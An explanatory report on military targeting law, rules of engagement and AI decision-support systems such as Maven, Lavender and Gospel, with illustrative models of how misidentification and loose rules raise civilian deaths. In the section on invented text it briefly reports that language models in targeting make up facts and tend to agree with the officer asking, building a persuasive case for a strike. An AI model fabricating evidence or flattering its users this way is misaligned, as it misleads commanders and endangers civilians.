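# Rules of engagement and commander oversight of AI-generated targets

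## How a target gets from intelligence to a strike, and who decides

Rules of engagement are the orders that tell soldiers, pilots and drone crews when they may use force, against whom and within what limits. Armed forces now also use software that sifts intelligence and recommends people and places to attack. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) lists reported uses by Israel in Gaza, by both sides in Ukraine and by the United States against the Houthi movement in Yemen. When the software is wrong, the harm depends heavily on how sure the orders require an officer to be, how many bystander deaths they allow, whose approval they require for the strike, and whether they require someone to look at the target again before a crew releases the weapon.

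Targeting is the military term for choosing what to attack and matching a weapon or other means to it. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a public manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, describes the process in detail and divides it into six phases. Dorsey gives much the same six as the general pattern among militaries. Reading current US manuals online requires a military access card, according to a chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025), so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the 2018 text has changed.

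Two imaginary targets illustrate the process: a warehouse where analysts believe an armed group stores rockets, and a man they believe commands the unit that fires them.

### The law of war and the rules of engagement

The duty of distinction requires an attacker to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) defines a civilian as someone outside the military who takes no direct part in hostilities, so a person's status depends heavily on what they do. The Pentagon told the journalist Charlie Savage, in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, that people who provide support services to an armed group, without belonging to it or fighting, count as non-combatants. By that answer, the commander of a rocket unit is a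 lawful target, but a driver who only brings the unit its food is not, even if the two are often together.

The proportionality test applies once the target itself is lawful. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Dorsey quotes, prohibits an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander could expect before the attack, and it sets no numerical limit on civilian harm. Civilian deaths beside a warehouse do not by themselves make a strike on it unlawful, but if the warehouse holds only flour, destroying it brings no military advantage to weigh against those deaths.

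The duty to take precautions in attack requires planners to do everything feasible to limit civilian harm. For the warehouse, that could mean changing the aimpoint or the direction of approach, or using a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside. The Pentagon has revised its Law of War manual to put more weight on such steps, as AP reported in *New War Rules Emphasize Need To Avoid Civilian Casualties*.

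A commander may make rules of engagement much stricter than the law but cannot use them to permit what the law forbids. Under US doctrine, a target must satisfy both. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the US war in Afghanistan, recalled that at first every bomb dropped in the country needed a four-star general's approval. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty of no collateral damage. Deptula thinks such rules also lead to deaths, and blames them for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar.

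An individual's judgement can be stricter than both the law and the rules of engagement. Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot, told the same magazine that when he was escorting a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010, both allowed him to bomb the buildings from which fighters were shooting at it. He held back because he feared killing townspeople, and a gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

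The no-strike list also combines law and policy. It is a register of hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other places that forces must not attack. The law protects some of these sites, while others are listed because a commander or government wants them spared. Germany stated in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), that attacking a listed site is not always illegal, because the site may be listed for policy reasons. A site can also lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the list's data can be out of date.

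### Building the target file

The joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, issues guidance before anyone examines the warehouse. The guidance covers which targets matter most, what criteria identify them, and who else may validate targets or approve the final list.

In the next step, target development, intelligence analysts and targeting officers open an electronic folder on the warehouse and record its location, what it does for the enemy, and any operational or legal concerns. They work out how much the rocket unit depends on the building and how quickly the unit could replace it. People get folders too, and the target development standards in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01* have separate annexes for individuals and for equipment. People move, so information about a person's location goes out of date much sooner than a building's coordinates.

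Vetting lets the wider intelligence community assess whether a target is correctly described in its file. It is optional, and the joint force commander requests it where the risk of mischaracterisation seems high or where a site may have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies and take effort away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' replies do not bind the commander, who may strike despite them. This is a reasonable way to ration analysts' time, but vetting can catch a mistake only if somebody already has doubts about the target. If everyone confidently takes a flour store for a rocket store, the agencies may never be asked to review it.

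Candidates then go to a validation board or similar body, which checks them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The command's legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law and how to interpret the rules. Valid targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

Nomination means proposing a valid target for action in a particular period. The commanders of the air, land and other components submit nominations, and staff merge them into a single list in order of priority. The joint force commander then approves, changes or rejects the list. The commander may delegate the drafting, and approval may also be delegated in guidance issued at the outset.

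### How sure, and how many bystanders

Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that a target is what officers take it to be. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target, without giving a percentage. The 2018 manual instead describes the means of identification, including visual recognition, electronic sensors and friend-or-foe systems. The Joint Chiefs' *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) leaves the procedures and requirements for identification to the combatant commands, which run US operations in each region of the world. Staff are to establish positive identification during target development and again before the attack.

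A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian buildings. In the US method, a trained analyst draws a hazard area around the warehouse and looks for civilian objects inside it. The first of five levels uses a radius wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If the area is clear, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If not, the analyst moves up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon and its fuse shrink the area. At the first three levels, the area ends where an unprotected person standing in the open would have less than a 10 percent chance of serious wounds. At level four, the analyst looks at structural damage to neighbouring buildings.

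Only level five produces a casualty figure. It uses tables of daytime and nighttime population density, any available observations of local habits, and a factor for the share of people present who are likely to become casualties. The current edition of the instruction dates from July 2024, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers all five levels. The course takes five days, and analysts must score at least 80 percent on each of two exams to qualify.

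The method leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passers-by and people in passing cars. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, which matters when the target is a building full of rockets. Misidentification appears to be a larger gap. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, feedback from operations indicated that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The estimate mainly covers what surrounds the target. Analysts estimate how many civilians are in the target itself when they have recognised that it has a civilian use, so they would largely miss the workers in a flour store mistaken for a rocket store.

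The casualty cut-off value is the number of forecast civilian deaths above which a strike needs a more senior decision or may not go ahead. The US version counted casualties, and a strike forecast to exceed it went to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless the rules of engagement delegated the decision. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, where the value was zero and the attack killed civilians anyway. A strike below the cut-off can still be legally disproportionate if the target has little military importance.

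The Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. It later told Defense Daily that the change was among the lessons it had drawn from the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Under US doctrine from the same year, no numerical process or casualty estimate may settle the decision to strike on its own.

### Approval, strike and assessment

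The target engagement authority is the commander or official who may approve a given strike. For the warehouse, that could be the joint force commander or a subordinate to whom the commander has delegated the authority. If the expected collateral damage exceeds the limits for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Delegation makes strikes faster and lets more junior people make the decision, but it is less clear whether it also kills more civilians. The US military reviewed its own campaign against Islamic State and concluded that delegating this authority was not a major factor in the rises in civilian casualties between 2015 and 2017, as The Cipher Brief noted in *After Israel’s Retaliation Against Iran, What Comes Next?*

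Once the plan is approved, a unit receives orders and the operators (a bomber or drone crew, for example) plan the mission in detail. Staff should check that the warehouse still matters to the operation and that its location is accurate. The intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns, especially if much time has passed since validation. Old imagery is a particular danger. Under the 2009 instruction, commands were to use imagery no more than 90 days old for damage estimates, or 180 days if nothing suggested the area had changed. Under the 2015 edition, an analyst who has nothing newer than 90 days must present the added risk to the commander, who can still go ahead.

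After the strike, assessment staff judge whether the weapon hit, what it did to the target, what collateral damage it caused and whether to attack again. The standard of proof for civilian deaths differs from the one for identifying targets. In its report on 2025, the US Department of War counts civilian casualties that it finds "more likely than not" to have occurred.

### Planned strikes and strikes at short notice

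The warehouse is a deliberate target because staff know about it in advance and can schedule the attack. An attack on the man is harder to schedule. Planners may complete his file and then wait for him to appear, which makes him an "on-call" target, or a drone crew may come across him with no plan in place. Dynamic targeting handles such opportunities, usually within the current 24 hours. US forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Positive identification happens in the "fix" step, when sensors confirm who or what the target is and its exact location. Validation and approval happen in the "target" step.

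The same legal duties and general standards of diligence apply to short-notice targets, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that officers may know less about such a target before they strike it. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out every step, with a much shorter approval process. Aircrew or a controller on the ground may also make a shorter "field" estimate of the damage, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that creates an opportunity for increased risk, and they want at least one certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain.

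### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides whether to strike. Militaries have used simpler versions for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula, so the same input always produces the same answer. Newer systems, such as the US Maven Smart System and Israel's Lavender, learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to a result.

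An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. With decision-support software, a person decides whether to act on the recommendation. The software can be used in almost every step of the targeting cycle, from spotting a warehouse in satellite images to choosing a bomb for it. It can also help to protect civilians. A tool from the US company Palantir searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, using the no-strike list and any other data the customer adds. The protection it gives depends on the radius, data and number of checks the user chooses.

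Diplomatic talks on military AI have concentrated on autonomous weapons, partly because decision-support software looks safer with a person between it and the strike. Dorsey traces that view to an assumption that human review will correct the software's mistakes, and argues that the view underestimates how much the software shapes the decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because in many reported cases the software appears to have reduced the human role.

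## How software produces targets, and the errors it makes

The number of mistakes human reviewers would have to correct depends on how the software works and what commanders ask of it. The two designs outsiders know most about do different jobs. The US military's Maven Smart System collects intelligence in one place, marks objects such as tanks in images and helps staff match a weapon to a target. Israel's Lavender reportedly scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known fighters, while a companion system, Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

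### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, gives the example of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

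The first version only looked for objects in that video. Google worked on it but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018, and Palantir became the main partner. Its Maven Smart System is a much broader platform. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a think-tank study that draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, describes how a user gets from raw data to a strike.

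The work begins with data fusion, which puts information from many sources on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 179 sources, and industry contacts told CSIS that the number had since risen significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Analysts previously used several disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. On the shared map, an analyst studying the suspected rocket warehouse can see a satellite image, a truck's radar track and an intercepted call in the same place.

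Image recognition comes next, using a model that engineers train on labelled pictures until it can pick out similar objects in new ones. Maven's screen marks a potential target, such as a ship, with a yellow box and no-strike zones with blue boxes. Analysts are supposed to check the labels. Even a correct label on a truck doesn't show who owns the truck or whether it carries rockets or flour.

Once the user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike, send the order from the same screen, and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Public descriptions explain the ranking of weapons better than the ranking of targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) includes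 prioritising targets among the steps soldiers practise with Maven, but omits operational details because US forces still use the system.

The newest layer is large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to questions. Anthropic's Claude was the first in Maven. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official has since sworn in a court filing that xAI's Grok contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war. Users can ask the models about documents they have uploaded or ask for suggested courses of action. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that the models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of image detections.

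Accounts differ on how close the language models come to choosing targets. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Claude analyses the combined data, recommends targets and suggests the type of force to use. Manson told Bateman that the language models do not find targets through image recognition but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model that never processes images can still draw an officer's attention to one site rather than another when it summarises the reports.

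### Lavender and Gospel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have not let outsiders examine their systems, so nobody else can determine exactly what the systems do, as Sylvia (2025) points out. Most public detail comes from intelligence sources who spoke to two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* revealed the system of that name in April 2024.

The US National Security Agency's Skynet program had already scored people in this way. It analysed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to see where people travelled and whom they contacted, then scored them as possible couriers for terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that the scores informed drone strikes, though probably as only one part of identifying a target.

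Lavender reportedly began with people whom Israeli intelligence had already identified as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its training data included photos, phone information, communication patterns and social media connections, according to Fortune (2024). From these, the software learned which features the known members had in common, then searched the general population for them. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes +972's explanation that someone with several incriminating features would get a high rating and so become a potential target. The software rated almost everyone in Gaza on a scale from 1 to 100. At one point, the list of potential targets reportedly held as many as 37,000 people.

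A high score shows only that a person resembles known members in the data, and that person may not belong to an armed group or fight for one. For example, the driver who brings food to the imaginary rocket unit phones the same people as the unit's commander, travels the same roads and moves house when the unit moves. He could score nearly as high as the commander, although he is a civilian by the Pentagon's description of non-combatants.

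The Israeli army denies that Lavender is a target list. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it calls the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The same article cites Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who consider such tools a very preliminary part of targeting. The army's own explanation, IDF (2024, last updated October 2026), describes the software as big-data processing of a kind that militaries use worldwide. The army and those who call Lavender a target list disagree less about the software than about what officers did with its output, because a database that scores each name works as a target list if officers approve names based on their scores.

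Less is public about how Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, works. It generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024). The Jerusalem Post mentions intercepted communications and satellite footage among Gospel's inputs. The army says that Gospel extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to a researcher, and that operational and legal teams then examine them. +972's sources said that its recommendations included private homes where suspected members of armed groups lived. If a house is listed because of who lives there, a mistake about that person makes the house a mistaken target and exposes everyone else in it to the strike.

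A third tool, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked people on the target list and showed when they had entered their homes, apparently using mobile phone locations. Errors can pass from one system to the next because Lavender produces a name, Where's Daddy? supplies a place and time, and neither step checks whether the name belongs on the list.

### Wrong labels and early test results

Image recognition can miss a tank or label a tractor as one. Maven's early record was mixed. Special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that after a week in the first combat trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy.

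Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven Smart System correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snowfall. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same 60 and 84 percent for objects in general and notes that the training data emphasised deserts, so the software did worse elsewhere. The Independent cites US officials who told Bloomberg that accuracy could drop below 30 percent in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. These two accounts of deserts are hard to reconcile, but they agree that performance depended heavily on the setting, so a single accuracy figure for Maven would mean little.

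The published figures also omit how often the software or the analysts mistook something else, such as a tractor or a water truck, for a tank. The software's 60 percent success rate covers only real tanks, as does the analysts' 84 percent. The missing figure matters most to civilians, because a false identification may lead to a strike on a farmer, whereas a missed tank is a lost opportunity for the attacker.

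These results are now out of date. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, US staff found that their models were not suited to snow or tanks. They gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, using images of the long column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed changing weather degrade an algorithm and had worked with the developers to improve it. In May 2024, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, claimed that the agency's models met or exceeded human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

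Whitworth's claim is newer than the tank test and much more favourable, but Nadibaidze and colleagues quote it without a percentage or any test conditions, so readers cannot tell from it how often the models label civilian vehicles as military ones. The 60 percent figure is not a sound basis for judging the software of 2026, and one good result may not carry over to a new battlefield. Manson warns of algorithmic drift, in which a model becomes less accurate over time. The Independent lists dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder Maven, and an enemy who learns what the software looks for can build better decoys.

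Face recognition fails in a similar way. Poor light, movement and awkward angles make the software more likely to match a civilian's face to a known fighter's, and the Lieber Institute notes that images from Gaza often have these problems. Better models and clearer pictures should reduce both these errors and the mislabelling of tractors as tanks.

### Invented text

Language models sometimes make up facts or citations and present them as genuine. In targeting, a model's summary could include a sighting of rockets that no source reported. Models also tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who requests evidence that a warehouse holds rockets may get a more persuasive case that it does than one who asks what the building is for.

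A better model would probably invent less, and software can make the remaining inventions easier to find by linking each statement to the original report. Manson describes another safeguard, in which the model checks its answer before the user sees it, but does not know how widely the US military applies such measures. Manson judged in GZERO Media (2026) that the military knew about invention, bias and excessive agreement but did not yet have sufficient fixes for any.

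### Errors that survive a better model

A model can classify a building correctly and still support a bad strike if the intelligence about the building is out of date. Suppose an armed group kept rockets in a warehouse two years ago, then left, and a flour merchant moved in. The image model would still correctly identify the building as a warehouse, but the target file would be wrong about what is inside. According to recent reporting cited by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. No one has publicly attributed that strike to an AI error.

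Software could help with old files if it displayed the age of each claim or compared the site with recent images, but it would still need current data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied whether similar software could speed up ammunition supply and the planning of air sorties. The main obstacle was access to data, much of which existed only at individual units in slides and spreadsheets. Identifying targets is a different task, but a no-strike entry or a note that a building has changed hands could also stay at one unit and never reach the software.

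Phone tracking can cause a different mistake, because the software locates a handset and officers infer from it where a person is. If the commander of the rocket unit gives his old phone to his driver, the location may be accurate to within metres but lead to the wrong man. A better estimate of whether the commander is a fighter would not prevent this. A model might detect a sudden change in the phone's calling pattern, but seeing the man before the strike would be more reliable. The rules for positive identification determine whether anyone has to do that.

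A loose definition of "fighter" is even harder to correct with software, because the model learns the definition from its training examples. Lavender's training data reportedly included some Palestinian civil defence workers. GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender* quotes a source who worked with the training team as saying that some data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff the source did not consider militants. If the training set labels such people as fighters, the model will flag similar people, and a more capable model would match this wrong definition more closely.

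Testing may not expose the problem either. If the people who check the results use the same definition, they will count a civil defence worker on the list as a correct identification, and the reported accuracy will go up. Whoever decides which groups count as fighters has to correct the definition, ideally with a lawyer's advice before training begins.

The same risk applies to image recognition. Dorsey told The Independent that the United States had used "military age male" as a criterion, and speculated that someone might program a vision model to look for people carrying weapons. A model might become very good at finding both groups, but neither being a man of a certain age nor carrying a gun makes someone a lawful target.

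### Why small error rates can fill a list with civilians

Even with a sound definition and fresh data, the errors of a system that scores a whole population depend on the base rate, which is the share of that population who are fighters. Where civilians greatly outnumber fighters, wrongly flagging even a small percentage of civilians can produce a large number of false targets.

Suppose a population has 500,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 470,000 are civilians. These figures are illustrative and do not describe Lavender or any other real system. The software scores everyone, and a commander decides how high a score must be to put someone on the target list. Lowering that threshold puts more fighters on the list, but also more civilians.

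| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of fighters detected | 90% | 95% |
| Share of civilians wrongly listed | 1% | 3% |
| Fighters on the list | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Civilians on the list | 4,700 | 14,100 |
| Share of the list that is right | 85% | 67% |

The last row is the number of fighters on the list divided by the total number of names. For a population of F fighters and C civilians, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate a, it equals dF / (dF + aC). The misidentification rate, the share of nominated targets that are not lawful targets, is 100 percent minus this figure, or about 15 percent at the higher threshold and 33 percent at the lower one.

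Lowering the threshold adds 1,500 fighters and 9,400 civilians to the list, so only about 14 percent of the 10,900 new names are right. The lower threshold looks only slightly worse if one reads just the error rates. A commander who lowers it because the existing list is mostly accurate would be assuming that the new names are as accurate as the old ones.

"Accuracy" can also mean different things. At the higher threshold, the software classifies 98.5 percent of all 500,000 adults correctly because it leaves nearly all the civilians off its list, but 15 percent of the people on that list are civilians. A program that listed nobody would be 94 percent accurate by the same measure. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure therefore needs to say whether it refers to the whole population, the fighters or the list. Lavender's reported 90 percent came from a check on a sample of its list, so it appears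 to describe the share of listed names that were correct.

The results also change with the number of fighters. If only 5,000 of the 500,000 adults were fighters, the higher threshold would list 4,500 of them and 4,950 civilians. More than half the people on the list would be civilians, even though the software's error rates had not changed. A system that worked well in an area with many fighters could do much worse in one with few.

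A better model improves the choices available. If it detected 95 percent of fighters with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the list drawn from the original population would contain 28,500 fighters and 2,350 civilians, so about 92 percent of the names would be right. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and lowering it to get more names could cancel the gain in accuracy. Choosing the threshold means deciding how many civilians the army is willing to put on the list, so it is a command decision even if an engineer enters the number. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, also held people responsible for how armies use such systems, saying in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that "those are human decisions".

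### How much more the software produces

The best-known productivity figure for Maven comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In these exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the work between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise.

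The reduction in staff is large enough that it would probably still be impressive under a stricter comparison. But the exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets, and the corps' leadership judged progress by how efficient the targeting was. Probasco gives no misidentification rate for either cell, so the comparison supports the claim that far fewer people can do the work but doesn't show whether they make fewer mistakes.

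Army leaders also hoped that units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets they rejected as well as those they chose. Probasco reported this as a goal in 2024, but The Independent, citing Whitworth, treats 1,000 recommendations an hour as something Maven can already do. If a cell of 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally and worked without a pause, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

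Claims about daily output are higher still. According to Manson in GZERO Media, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS takes a similar figure from Manson's book, in which an unnamed official credits language models with a fivefold increase in speed on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. Both figures come from Manson, so they do not confirm each other, and neither comes with a published trial. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Processing a target does not mean striking it, and higher capacity could in principle mean that staff reject more bad candidates.

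Israeli officers reported a similar acceleration before the war in Gaza. In December 2022, chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said the army was identifying as many targets in a month as it previously had in a year. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* links to a report that Israel's AI produced 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza.

The army said in a statement carried by the NZ Herald that the tools had also "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". That is plausible if analysts use the time they save to check each target against more intelligence, but the extra information may do little good if their superiors ask for more targets instead. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found that the evidence pointed to speed rather than accuracy, and Sylvia concluded that the army was using AI to expand and accelerate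 its targeting rather than refine it.

In October 2023, an Israeli colonel told The Jerusalem Post that, with AI's help, the army was for the first time assembling new targets faster than it could attack them. If so, a shortage of targets would no longer limit the number of strikes, which would depend more on the supply of aircraft and bombs and on what commanders would approve.

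## How a commander's rules multiply errors

Suppose a target list wrongly names a man as a fighter. If a drone crew attacks him on an empty road, one civilian dies. If the crew attacks him at home in a block of flats, his neighbours may die too. If an officer rechecks his file and removes his name, nobody dies. The software makes the same mistake in all three cases, and the commander's rules largely determine the outcome.

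### A simple model

A short formula shows how large the difference can be. N is the number of targets nominated, e is the misidentification rate, r is the catch rate (the share of misidentified targets that human review removes before a strike), and k is the average number of bystanders each strike kills. For simplicity, each target is one person, everyone wrongly listed is a civilian, and forces strike every target that reviewers leave on the list.

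Forces then strike (1 − e)N lawful targets and kill k bystanders each time. They also strike e(1 − r)N wrong targets, and each of those strikes kills k bystanders plus the person on the list. The expected number of civilian deaths is:

N[(1 − e)k + e(1 − r)(1 + k)]

The table uses illustrative figures for 1,000 nominations, of which 10 percent are wrong. Under strict rules, reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong entries and one bystander dies for every five strikes (k = 0.2). Under loose rules, reviewers catch none of them and each strike kills five bystanders on average. The middle rows show the results when a commander loosens only the review or only the limit on bystander deaths.

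| | Deaths in strikes on lawful targets | Deaths in strikes on wrong targets | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict rules (r = 80%, k = 0.2) | 180 | 24 | 204 |
| No review, few bystanders (r = 0, k = 0.2) | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Good review, many bystanders (r = 80%, k = 5) | 4,500 | 120 | 4,620 |
| Loose rules (r = 0, k = 5) | 4,500 | 600 | 5,100 |

With the same software and the same list, strikes under the loose rules kill 25 times as many civilians as strikes under the strict ones. The expected number of deaths from a single wrong entry, (1 − r)(1 + k), also rises 25-fold, from 0.24 to 6.

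Even so, bystanders killed in strikes on lawful targets account for 88 percent of the deaths under the loose rules. If software made no mistakes and listed 1,000 lawful targets, and each strike killed five bystanders, 5,000 civilians would still die. Dropping review alone adds 96 deaths to the total under the strict rules, while accepting more bystander deaths alone adds 4,416.

Misidentification accounts for a larger share of civilian deaths when strikes kill fewer bystanders. Its share is 40 percent in the second row. With the same error rate and no review, it would exceed half if k fell below 0.125, or one bystander death for every eight strikes. If an air force chooses its weapons and aimpoints very carefully, most of the civilians it kills could therefore be people it mistook for fighters.

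### What each rule changes

The required degree of certainty affects both e and r because it determines how much evidence an officer needs to put a target on the list or leave it there. The US standard of "reasonable certainty" can be met with weak evidence. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria that Khan, a journalist, obtained by suing the Pentagon. One assessment concerns a strike on two homes in Mosul in September 2015 that killed four civilians. Analysts had watched up to seven men outside a villa, some of them opening and closing a gate for cars, and took this as a sign that Islamic State controlled the building. They saw no weapons, but reasoned that the group kept its weapons out of sight.

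On that reasoning, the absence of weapons could never have ruled out the house as a target. A rule requiring more hours of video might have, since the military later concluded that more footage could have shown women and domestic activity.

A low standard can also allow one mistake to justify the next. In November 2016, a special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria. It hit a truck leaving a walled compound, thought it saw secondary explosions, and took them as confirmation that the truck carried explosive material. Based on that, it got approval to strike three buildings in the compound. Analysts later found that there had been no secondary explosions and that the site was more likely a cotton gin. The task force still defended the target, arguing that Islamic State earned money from cotton.

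The casualty cut-off value is supposed to limit k. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) quotes officials who put the cut-off at up to 10 in some areas during the war against Islamic State. A retired officer told the paper that it had been nine in Afghanistan in 2010 and as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007. In Gaza, Israeli officers could reportedly accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter. These figures cap the forecast for a single strike. A force with a cut-off of 10 may expect no civilian deaths in most strikes, so its k could be far lower than 10.

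The real toll can also be far higher than the forecast. In June 2015, US officers planning to bomb a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, forecast no civilian deaths. They did not know that displaced families were living around the industrial district. The strike set off the factory's explosives and killed as many as 70 civilians, according to a military investigation that Hathaway and Khan cite. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the damage estimate "executable", and that this was standard practice in the campaign.

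When an estimate of civilian harm came out too high, superiors would ask planners to recommend weapons with a smaller blast radius. Such weapons can protect people near an ordinary building, but at a bomb factory they mostly lower the estimate rather than the danger, because the US method leaves out secondary explosions, which were the main danger at Hawija.

Planners can also bypass a cut-off if the number of deaths they may accept rises with the value of the target. In early 2017, planners saw three children on the roof of a house where they believed Islamic State fighters slept, and sent the file back for review. By the next day the casualty estimate included the children, but the file now described the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that officers could strike without higher approval. New York Times reporters later found that the strike had killed 12 civilians. They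 found no sign of an Islamic State target at the site, although the group had used a building across the street.

Even an estimate made in good faith can distort a commander's decision. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which the first figure a commander sees influences later judgement even after new information arrives, and thinks a cut-off value carries the same risk. The Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018, which could have reduced that risk. Hathaway and Khan regard the removal as a loosening, because a high forecast no longer automatically sent a strike to a more senior officer. Both effects are plausible, and which was larger depends on what replaced the value. Defense Daily later reported that officials and campaigners were still discussing whether to bring it back or use a test without numbers.

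A more senior approver can raise r or lower k, but mainly by bringing or requesting new information. A general who reads the same mistaken file as a captain may well approve the same strike.

The US drone campaigns in Yemen and Somalia under President Obama had an unusually long chain of approval. According to The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, a file on a person went from the task force to the regional command, then to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and a committee of top advisers, and finally to the president. Obama approved each target but not each individual strike. For 2016, the government reported one non-combatant death from counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities.

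That figure fits the idea that strict approval saves lives, but it is weak evidence. In a debate described in Opinio Juris' *Civilian Casualties and the Law-Policy Conundrum* (2017), Gabor Rona argued that the figure was not credible, largely because the government had applied the law of war outside armed conflict. A campaign against selected individuals is also very different from a battle for a city.

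Units can sometimes avoid the senior approver altogether. According to Margulies's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, some US targeting units relied too heavily on claims that they were defending themselves or their partners against an imminent threat, which allowed them to bypass the procedures senior commanders had imposed on planned strikes.

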